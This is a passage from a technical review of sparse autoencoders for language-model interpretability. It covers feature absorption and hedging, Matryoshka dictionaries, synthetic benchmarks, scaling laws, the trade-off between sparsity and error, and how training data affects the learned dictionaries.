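| Activations on other S words | Parent 1 | Parent 1 |
| Activations on "short" | Parent 1, child 1 | Parent 0, child 1.41 |
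| Average sum of activations | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption has the lower L1 penalty and L0, so training favours it. The parent latent now means "starts with S, except for 'short'", although its decoder direction is still exactly right. In the paper's proof, the summed activation falls by the child's frequency, here 0.05, times the degree of absorption. The reduction in the table is smaller because every decoder direction there has length 1, while the proof lets the child's direction grow longer.

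The team trained a four-latent autoencoder on four features with these frequencies. When the features were independent, it recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the autoencoder absorbed the parent, feature 0, as in the table, but the two independent features were unaffected. When the parent's strength varied, absorption was partial, and the parent latent still activated alongside the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy, since the parent latent's activation on the pair was only 0.67 even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

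They then looked for absorption in *Gemma Scope*, using the first letter of a token as the parent feature. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but does not activate on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" activates instead. Switching off this second latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over the parent's role in the model's computation, at least for this word.

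The team found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where the parent latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates.

The first-letter test complicates the case for an L0 of 200. The single best latent for each letter was most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, and at 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, since they vary by letter. The test also used one latent per concept and different autoencoders from those in *Sparse but Wrong*. Still, the best L0 for reading concepts from a dictionary seems to depend on the concepts and on how many latents the reader combines.

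A strong penalty can also erase the children and keep only the parent. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, derives when this happens under a penalty λ on the number of active latents. Suppose $k$ children are active, each with a part of size α that the parent doesn't cover. Using $k$ child latents costs $k\lambda$. Using only the parent latent costs λ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The parent alone is cheaper when

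$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

For three children with α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. In dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M, the gaps between parent and child decoder directions were ordered as the theory predicts. On word families that Zhang had held out for testing, the partial correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, well outside the range for randomly assembled families.

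### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, but when the dictionary has too few latents, the reconstruction loss leads them to mix correlated features. *Feature Hedging* is named after this effect, and *Sparse but Wrong* treats the mixing at low L0 as another form of it.

With only one latent for the same parent and child, a latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child in 5% of samples, and the average error is 0.05. The best single direction is (0.97, 0.23), which contains about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent and has an average error of 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent autoencoder on features with these frequencies, both its encoder and its decoder learned roughly this mixture.

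Raising the L1 penalty does not prevent mixing here, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one. A high enough penalty can prevent mixing if the features are only weakly correlated and the child also occurs alone, but it does not prevent negative mixing between negatively correlated features. With two latents, the autoencoder correctly learned both features that were correlated but not parent and child, so the mixing in these tests was caused by having too few latents.

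To look for hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If a new latent learned a feature that an old latent had partly contained, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They compared this movement with movement along random directions, and with movement in copies trained on the same text without the extra latents. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the widest they tried.

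In one case, a single added latent came to respond to stylesheet code in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction detected "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link web pages to stylesheets.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder is a set of nested dictionaries, named after the Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed it as a remedy for absorption. They choose a list of sizes $\mathcal{M}$, such as 2,048, 6,144 and so on up to the full width, and require the first $s$ latents to reconstruct the vector on their own for every size $s$ in the list:

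$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d - \sum_{i=1}^{s} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\|^2 .$$

The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. The earliest latents appear in every reconstruction, so training pushes them towards general features, while later latents can be more specific.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent. If absorption turns that latent off for "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. If the latent stays on, the error is 1. Since "short" makes up 5% of samples, absorption now adds 0.05 to the average error, which outweighs the saving in the table unless the sparsity penalty is large.

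The team tested this on a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. In the standard autoencoder, the parent latents switched off when their children were active. The Matryoshka version kept them on and recovered the true directions with little overlap.

They then trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and measured absorption with the first-letter test. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK spread the information over three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Given the results on synthetic data, the higher error does not mean the dictionary is worse.

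The remedy causes hedging, which its designers did not measure, because the smallest nested dictionary is a narrow autoencoder. In the example, its one latent reconstructs with less error if it tilts a quarter of the way towards the child. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds it, so the right weight can make the two effects roughly cancel. For a parent feature with three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents.

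On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and some other measures over both the standard and the Matryoshka versions. One measure of how well latents isolate a concept improved with higher weights instead, which the researchers could not explain. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every parent and child. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, learn the same general latents.

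### Larger benchmarks from 2026

The experiments above use at most 50 features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scales the design up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an L0 of 34. A few features are common and most are rare. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies, and there are also random correlations between features. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

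No method recovered the features cleanly. Matryoshka dictionaries did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when a feature is active. Logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the correct labels, reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The vectors therefore contained most of the information, but the autoencoders failed to separate it. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal at an L0 of 20 to 25.

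The benchmark also included matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstructions, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the team reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more, its reconstructions improved while this match got worse. This supports the old worry that a stronger encoder can improve reconstruction without learning the true features. The evidence covers only one method on artificial data, so it doesn't rule out other multi-step encoders.

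Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report much worse recovery on a harder problem. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the true L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it:

| Method | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, mostly rare features |
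|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

On the data with mostly rare features, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost exclusively the frequent features. The correct L0 and enough latents are therefore not sufficient to recover the true features, and a method can reconstruct the data fairly well with a dictionary that is almost completely wrong.

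The low scores partly reflect how crowded the space is. By the compressed-sensing estimate from the background, $k\log(d/k)$, finding 20 active features among 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions before the constant factor is included, and the data has exactly 100. For *SynthSAEBench* the estimate is about 210, well below its 768 dimensions. But TopK's 99.9% shows that the directions can be found when all features are equally common, so crowding alone doesn't explain the other methods' failure. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every sample, though they did not isolate the cause. This ranking is the opposite of the usual one on language models, so the choice of synthetic data can change which method scores best.

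Researchers can also use known features to check evaluation methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies these methods to 35 autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench*, to deliberately damaged copies of them, and to a perfect autoencoder built from the known features.

### Curved, dense and unevenly correlated features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because a method that fails when every feature is a straight direction is unlikely to work on a real model. They conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the assumption that features are straight directions. The failures show that autoencoders can go wrong even without curved features, but language models may still have such features, and a method that succeeds on this data could still fail on a real model.

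Some features seem to be curved, with values arranged in a circle. Such a feature has no single true L0, because the best number of active latents depends on the dictionary's width and on how much error is acceptable. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can represent every point on the circle with at most two active at once, while fifty evenly spaced latents can do so with one active and a squared error of at most 0.4% of the squared length. Neither *Sparse but Wrong* nor *SynthSAEBench* tests this case.

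The main datasets also lack dense features, which are active on most tokens. No feature in these datasets is meant to be active in more than about 40% of samples. Dense features make hierarchies harder to identify because a latent that is active on nearly every token is active whenever almost any other latent is, so it looks like a parent of unrelated concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues for this reason that being active together is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation.

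Uneven correlations probably threaten the general findings less. *Sparse but Wrong* leaves them out, on the grounds that simple correlations already cause mixing. *SynthSAEBench* varies the strength of the correlations, the depth of the hierarchies and the features' frequencies. Across these variations, Matryoshka dictionaries still had the best latents, and matching pursuit still gave the best reconstructions. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction and slightly lowered the F1 scores, as hedging predicts.

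Of the findings from synthetic data, the mechanisms have the best support on real models, where separate tests found both absorption and hedging. The numerical results transfer less well because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how much they overlap. Synthetic data therefore can't determine the right L0 or width for a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model.

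## Training sweeps on language models: error against sparsity

To choose an autoencoder's sparsity setting and width for a real language model, researchers train many autoencoders with different settings and compare the results. These sweeps show how much error each setting leaves, but researchers still have to decide how much error to accept.

### Making and reading a trade-off curve

To make a trade-off curve, a researcher fixes the language model, layer, text, dictionary width and training method, then trains one autoencoder at each of several sparsity settings. Each autoencoder is one point on the curve, with its L0 on the horizontal axis and its reconstruction error on the vertical axis. Many papers plot explained variance (1 minus the FVU) instead of error.

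He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, ran a sweep of this kind on Pythia-160M, with 8,192 latents and five values of λ. Raising λ from 0.4 to 1.8 cut L0 from about 160 to about 23 and raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.25 to 0.47. On average, each halving of L0 raised the FVU by about 25%.

The sweep illustrates the shape of a trade-off curve, but its numbers don't apply to activations because the team fitted the dictionary to rows of the model's unembedding matrix, taken from 32 points in its training. This matrix turns the last layer's vector into a score for each possible next token. The team also used a tanh penalty instead of L1 and measured explained variance on the same rows they trained on.

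Each value of λ corresponds to one point on the curve. Suppose the penalty is λ times L0, and compare an autoencoder with an L0 of 100 and an error of 0.30 to one with an L0 of 50 and an error of 0.36. The sparser one has the lower loss if 0.36 + 50λ < 0.30 + 100λ, or λ > 0.0012. So using one fewer active latent lowers the loss only if the error rises by less than λ.

A training method with a lower curve reconstructs better at every L0. Two single points are comparable only if they have the same L0, which using the same λ doesn't guarantee. In *Learning to Read Out*, widening the dictionary from 8,192 to 24,576 latents at λ = 0.3 raised explained variance from 0.776 to 0.920, but also raised L0 from 204 to about 287, so some of the improvement comes from the extra active latents. Changing the random starting weights had far less effect. Five seeds at the smaller width all gave an explained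 variance of 0.776, with L0 between 203.6 and 203.9.

A lower curve does not prove that a dictionary is better. On synthetic data, a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the correct one. If a single direction holds most of the variance, the FVU mostly measures the error along that direction, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also reports the error outside it.

### Scaling laws for width, sparsity and compute

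Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to sweeps on GPT-4, so that one could predict the error of an autoencoder before training it. For the best error achievable with a given amount of compute, they found

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $L$ is the FVU and $C$ is the training compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. The 0.09 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Ten times the compute cuts the rest of the error by only 18%, and halving it takes about 3,800 times the compute.

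Gao and colleagues call this way of choosing a width "arguably unprincipled". A language model's predictions are its product, but the product of an autoencoder is its latents, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error simply because it has more latents to choose from. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, and fitted a joint law for $n$ latents with $k$ active:

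$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k} .$$

The second term is again a floor, which depends on $k$ but not on the width. The formula gives these errors:

| Active latents | Error at 16,384 latents | Error at 131,072 latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Starting from the top left, making the dictionary eight times as wide reduces the error about as much as activating four times as many latents. Widening removes a larger share of the error above the floor when more latents are active, because of the product $\ln k\,\ln n$. The eightfold widening removes 29% of that error at $k = 32$ and 37% at $k = 128$.

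The law holds only for small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. It also requires enough training. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so doubling the width took about 57% more tokens. The team expects this scaling to break down eventually, because each latent would get a training signal from fewer tokens. Larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

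*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives more recent figures for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. With an L0 of 32, explained variance was 65.3%, 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0% at widths of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000. Each doubling gained less than the one before, and the paper's fitted law has a ceiling of 76.0% for unlimited width and data. A JumpReLU autoencoder with 32,000 latents but an L0 of about 100 explained 76.3%. Activating three times as many latents thus appears to raise explained variance about as much as unlimited widening would, although the different training method may explain part of the gain. Each figure comes from a single run.

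A law fitted at one layer may not hold at others. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of Gao's law that omits the floor to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 autoencoders from the first Gemma suite. In Gao's formula, the error above the floor falls as $n^{-0.181}$ at an L0 of 50. Zaher and colleagues found an exponent within about 0.03 of this at the same relative depth, five-sixths of the way through the network. The exponent was smaller in the middle and final layers, so widening the dictionary helped less there.

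They attribute the variation to the shape of the data. A dictionary of straight directions fits the activation vectors less well where they lie on a more curved surface. In the 9B model, their measure of curvature predicted the exponents of held-out layers with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The exponents are rough estimates, because most layers have autoencoders of only two widths and training length varied with width.

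### Choosing the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to plan a much larger run, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They treated the training loss at λ = 5 as a measure of quality. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, so the same compute can train a wide dictionary briefly or a narrow one for longer. In a sweep over latents and steps, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

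*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. It used a scaling analysis to choose the number of steps for the largest, and extrapolated the trend in the best learning rate. All three had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance.

The analysis optimised the loss but did not ensure that the latents were used. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead in the three runs, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live ones. Making the dictionary eight times as wide, from 4 to 34 million latents, gave only about 4.3 times as many live latents. Because all three runs used the same λ, they don't form a trade-off curve or show whether a different L0 would have been better.

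### Latents that tile a curved feature

Error can fall as a dictionary widens because the new latents represent rarer features, but it can also fall without any new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains that if a common feature is curved, such as a circle, extra latents can lower the loss by covering it in smaller arcs.

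They treat training as a problem of allocating latents. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens and the autoencoder gives it $n_i$ latents, the average loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i n_i = N ,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is active, and $N$ is the width. For a feature that is simply on or off, one latent is enough and a second adds nothing. If all features are like this, the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features.

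Now suppose that a circular feature is active on 10% of tokens and already has eight latents. If a ninth would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.01, it would reduce the average loss by 0.001. A latent for a new on/off feature that is active on 0.05% of tokens can reduce the average loss by at most 0.0005, if missing the feature adds 1 to the loss on each of those tokens. Training therefore favours the ninth latent on the circle.

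To see what happens in large dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent would be worth the same on every feature, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for all of them. This gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If β is larger than α, the number of features found (those with at least one latent) grows in proportion to the dictionary's width $N$. If β is smaller than α, the allocation falls off so steeply that the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents at any width, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, multiplying the number of latents by 10 would multiply the number of features found by only 5.4.

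A single curved feature can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved and the others were on/off, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

The total loss follows a smooth power law in both cases, so we can't tell from a scaling law whether new latents represent new features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders waste latents in this way, since nobody knows α or β for a language model. Small autoencoders trained on points of a circle tiled it with dozens of latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after a few latents. If real curved features vary in strength in the same way, tiling may not be a serious problem. The model also assumes that each latent serves only one feature, which isn't true when absorption occurs.

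### Do latents split or persist as the dictionary grows?

According to the older account, latents split as a dictionary gets wider. Where a small dictionary has one latent for a broad concept, a larger one has several narrower latents, as when Bricken and colleagues' single base64 latent became three. If this splitting continued indefinitely, the latents would depend mainly on the chosen width, and there would be no reason to prefer one dictionary's list of concepts over another's.

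Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a wider dictionary keeps much of what a smaller one learns. They assume that every vector is a sparse sum of "atomic" features, each with its own direction. They prove that a dictionary of $m$ latents with suitable sparsity then recovers the features whose frequency exceeds a constant times $T(m)$, the summed frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. Widening the dictionary lowers $T(m)$, so it should add rarer features while keeping the common ones.

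They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. Far more directions persisted than the theorem guarantees. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, for example, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, and $\sqrt{4{,}096}$ is only 64.

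Their results also suggest that some splitting may come from too low an L0, which would fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's findings on synthetic data. The best latent for text starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, as the older account predicts, but recovered in still larger dictionaries. The smaller dictionaries had used 32 or 64 active latents and the largest 128. When the team gave every dictionary 128, the dip disappeared.

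Other latents in small dictionaries mixed several concepts. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The 131,072-latent dictionary had separate latents for these.

The evidence comes only from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. A language model instead produces an activation vector for each token, which later layers use to predict the next token. Whether the same persistence holds for these activations remains untested.

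Matching latents by direction is also a lenient test. In the earlier absorption example, the parent latent's direction stayed exactly right even though the latent no longer activated on "short". When Peng and colleagues matched latents by when they activate, 60% persisted in one model and 66% in the other. The persistent latents, about 2,900, are also only about 2% of the dictionary's 131,072. The rest could be rare features, narrower versions of common ones, or latents that each cover part of a curve.

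### Choosing an operating point

Neither the trade-off curves nor the scaling laws single out a best L0 or width. Researchers need some further rule.

**A fixed band of L0.** The simplest rule is to keep L0 within a range, as the second Gemma suite does. This makes dictionaries directly comparable, and TopK and BatchTopK can satisfy the rule without a search. It also limits how many latents a person has to read for each token, which is the best reason to use it if the goal is human inspection.

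At the same L0, reconstruction error can differ between layers. With an L0 of 32, Koriagin and colleagues' autoencoders explained 71% of the variance at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and 68% at layer 15. The best L0 also depends on the use. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to explain as simple token patterns, but concentrated the effects of removing a latent on fewer output tokens. Single latents matched labelled concepts better as L0 rose, then worse at very high L0. An L0 band set too low can corrupt the dictionary, as it did on synthetic data.

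A researcher can instead set a minimum for loss recovered, which measures how well the autoencoder preserves the model's predictions, and choose the sparsest autoencoder that meets it. This rule is better if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, because a readable dictionary is of little use if it leaves out what the predictions depend on. Reconstruction error can't replace loss recovered here, because autoencoders with equal error can affect predictions differently. At an L0 of 128 and equal error, Gao and colleagues' TopK autoencoders damaged GPT-2 small's predictions less than other kinds did.

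The floor is hard to set because the usual scale, which compares the loss with that from zeroed activations, makes poor reconstructions look good. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, but GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. If zeroing the activations raised the loss by 10 nats (the natural-log unit of prediction loss), the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, a large increase for a language model. The compute comparison is easier to interpret, but it requires knowing how loss scales with compute in that model family. A strict floor also raises L0, perhaps to more active features than a person can read.

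**Description length.** L0 does not account for the width of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible vector. It would have the best possible L0 even though it would explain nothing.

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) propose judging an autoencoder by how briefly its latents describe the activations at a given accuracy. In their example on images of handwritten digits, this criterion favoured latents for substantial line segments over latents for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. They also require that a person can understand each latent separately.

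Specifying which 32 latents are active in a dictionary of $n$ takes $\log_2\binom{n}{32}$ bits, or about 330 bits for 16,384 latents and 426 for 131,072. In the narrower dictionary, 426 bits would be enough to specify 43 active latents. By Gao's law, the narrower dictionary's error is 0.51 with 32 active latents and 0.49 with 43. The wider dictionary's error with 32 is 0.42, so by this count its larger choice of latents accounts for only about a fifth of its advantage.

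The rule usefully puts width, L0 and error on one scale and penalises memorisation. But a full count must also assign weights to the activation strengths, the dictionary itself and the remaining error. The best dictionary depends on these weights, so choosing them takes the place of choosing λ. A short description may also not be one the language model uses.

End-to-end training is the most direct way to preserve the language model's predictions. A researcher inserts the autoencoder's reconstruction into the language model, runs the remaining layers, and replaces the squared error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones. The sparsity penalty or limit stays, and the language model's weights stay frozen, but the gradient passes back through the model's later layers to the autoencoder.

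For a small reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}$ at one token, and counting only its effect on the prediction at that token, this divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbf{e}^{\top} G\,\mathbf{e}, \qquad G = J^{\top}\Sigma J .$$

The matrix $J$ gives the change in the output scores for a small change in the activation vector, and Σ converts this into a change in the probabilities. Zaher and colleagues use $G$ to explain why squared error can be the wrong measure, but they don't train with $G$. With $G$, an error counts only as much as it changes the predictions. Suppose one direction has a variance of 9 but no effect on the output, while another has a variance of 1 and a strong effect. An autoencoder with one latent would represent the first direction under squared error and the second under the output loss.

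The case for this method is that it devotes a limited number of latents to what the model uses, but it takes more compute. For an autoencoder with 131,072 latents halfway through Gemma 2 9B, the usual estimates give about 6 billion operations per token for ordinary training and about 18 billion more for running the later layers forwards and backwards, which is four times the compute in total, not counting the original run. The later layers also need whole contexts, so the researcher can't shuffle vectors freely. And a low output loss doesn't guarantee a faithful reconstruction, because different activations can lead to the same predictions.

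Short fine-tuning uses less compute because it trains on squared error first and switches to the output loss, or a mixture of the two, only near the end. Switching for the last 5% of tokens raises the estimate above by 15% instead of 300%. The dictionary keeps most of what it learned from reconstruction, which preserves good latents but limits how far fine-tuning can correct any wrong ones that squared error produced.

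### What remains in the error

Even a wide dictionary leaves part of each vector unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) studies this remainder. Wider dictionaries would gradually remove it if it consisted only of rare features that did not yet have a latent, but would hardly help if it were unstructured noise. Gao and colleagues suggested noise as one reason their laws needed a floor, but also considered that activations might contain other kinds of structure.

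Two earlier findings summarised by Zaher and colleagues suggest that the remaining error is more than rare features or noise. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear part of the error, which a linear function of the activation vector can't predict, stayed roughly constant while the autoencoder's width grew tenfold. A linear function should predict at least part of the error from missing features that have straight directions. The error also can't be harmless noise, because it can raise the model's prediction loss several times as much as a random change of the same size, though the ratio varies by layer.

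Curvature is one possible source of the error. A few active latents can only produce points on a flat surface, and the gap between a flat surface and a curved one grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from where they touch. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces, with 32 active latents and up to 4,096 in the dictionary. Autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. On the curved ones, the surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast a wider dictionary reduced the error, and curvature best predicted the error left at the largest width.

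In Gemma 2, the estimated floors were higher at layers with more curvature and more dimensions, as this explanation predicts. But only six layers had autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate a floor, and curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models. The experiments on artificial surfaces show that curvature can cause a persistent error, but they don't measure how much of a language model's error it causes.

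### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a change to training that lowers the whole curve of error against sparsity. It starts from the dot product of each latent's encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. In trained autoencoders, these products form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. In a sparse autoencoder for Pythia, latents with higher products were more likely to reappear in a second, larger dictionary (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier to explain automatically (correlation 0.32).

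Their method fixes the product at 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free vector $\mathbf{a}_i$, from which the program computes the encoder row:

$$\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbf{a}_i + \frac{1-\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

For example, if $\mathbf{a}_i$ = (0.5, 0, 0) and the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), their dot product is 0.3. Adding $0.7\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to $\mathbf{a}_i$ gives the encoder row (0.92, 0.56, 0), whose dot product with $\mathbf{d}_i$ is 1. If the input is $s\,\mathbf{d}_i$, the latent's value is therefore $s$ before the bias is added.

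Aligned training is a looser constraint than making the encoder and decoder identical. In the background's worked example, changing latent 5's encoder row to (0, 0, −1.25) removed interference from latent 4. Aligned training allows this change because the new row's dot product with latent 5's decoder direction, (0, −0.6, −0.8), is still 1. Requiring identical matrices would rule out the change, and doing so made reconstruction worse in Brzozowski and Chung's comparison.

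The team trained autoencoders on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and four values of λ. At matched L0, aligned L1 autoencoders explained more of the variance and recovered more of the prediction loss on both models at all three widths. Alignment also improved two TopK-type methods on Gemma. Dead latents fell from about 20% to almost none in the smallest L1 dictionaries, and runs with different seeds learned more similar directions. Having more live latents may explain part of the better reconstruction, since the comparison doesn't separate this from the other effects of alignment.

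Most runs used 50 million tokens, far fewer than the published suites, but the reconstruction advantage on Gemma remained at 500 million. At the sparsest settings, however, aligned training combined with p-annealing, which gradually makes the sparsity penalty more like a count of active latents, recovered slightly less of the prediction loss than p-annealing alone. On Gemma, standard training was also slightly better up to an L0 of about 110 in a test of removing an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a classifier without damaging the rest. Many public dictionaries have an L0 in that range, so better reconstruction there may not make the latents more useful.

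## Training experiments on how much text and which text

The sweeps above changed the dictionary's width and sparsity but kept the training text fixed. More recent experiments vary the data to test how many activation vectors training needs and whether chats or specialist documents give more useful latents.

### Fewer activation vectors

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared them with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. The text came from FineWeb, an open web corpus, and the activations came from one layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used four training methods (the L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 latents.

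All runs used the same long stream of text, but the number of training vectors varied. The language model filled a buffer with vectors, and the autoencoder trained on a random 1%, 5%, 10% or 100% of them before the model refilled it. A run with 5 million vectors therefore drew them from about 500 million tokens of text. Running the language model on only 5 million tokens would produce a less varied dataset, and might give worse results.

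The damage to the language model's predictions came close to the reference level with a small fraction of the training vectors. For BatchTopK on Gemma, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, loss recovered was 0.979 with 5 million vectors, 0.985 with 25 or 50 million, and 0.987 with the reference run's 500 million. The unrecovered share was 2.1% at 5 million vectors, about 60% more than the reference's 1.3%, and at 25 million it was about 15% more.

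Other measures did not improve steadily with more data. The accuracy of the best single latent for a labelled concept rose slightly in the L1 dictionaries for Gemma, by 0.018 between 5 and 500 million vectors, but showed no clear trend with BatchTopK. Automated interpretability scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 over the same range, with most of the gain reached by 25 or 50 million vectors.

Absorption got worse with more training data in the L1 dictionaries for Gemma, where the absorption rate was on average 0.098 higher at 500 million vectors than at 5 million. The average also rose for the BatchTopK dictionaries, but the results varied too much between settings to be conclusive. One possible reason for the increase is that a dictionary trained on little data has fewer specific latents that can fire in place of the general ones.

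### Matching latents one to one

Two autoencoders can do equally well on all these tests but have different latents. To check for this, Ghosh and colleagues used Hungarian matching, an algorithm that paired every latent in a smaller run with exactly one latent in the reference so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible.

This differs from giving each latent its nearest neighbour. Suppose latents A and B have these similarities to reference latents X and Y:

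| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.87 | 0 |

X is the nearest neighbour of both A and B, but the algorithm can't match two latents in one dictionary to the same latent in the other. Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total of 0.94, while pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.64, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing.

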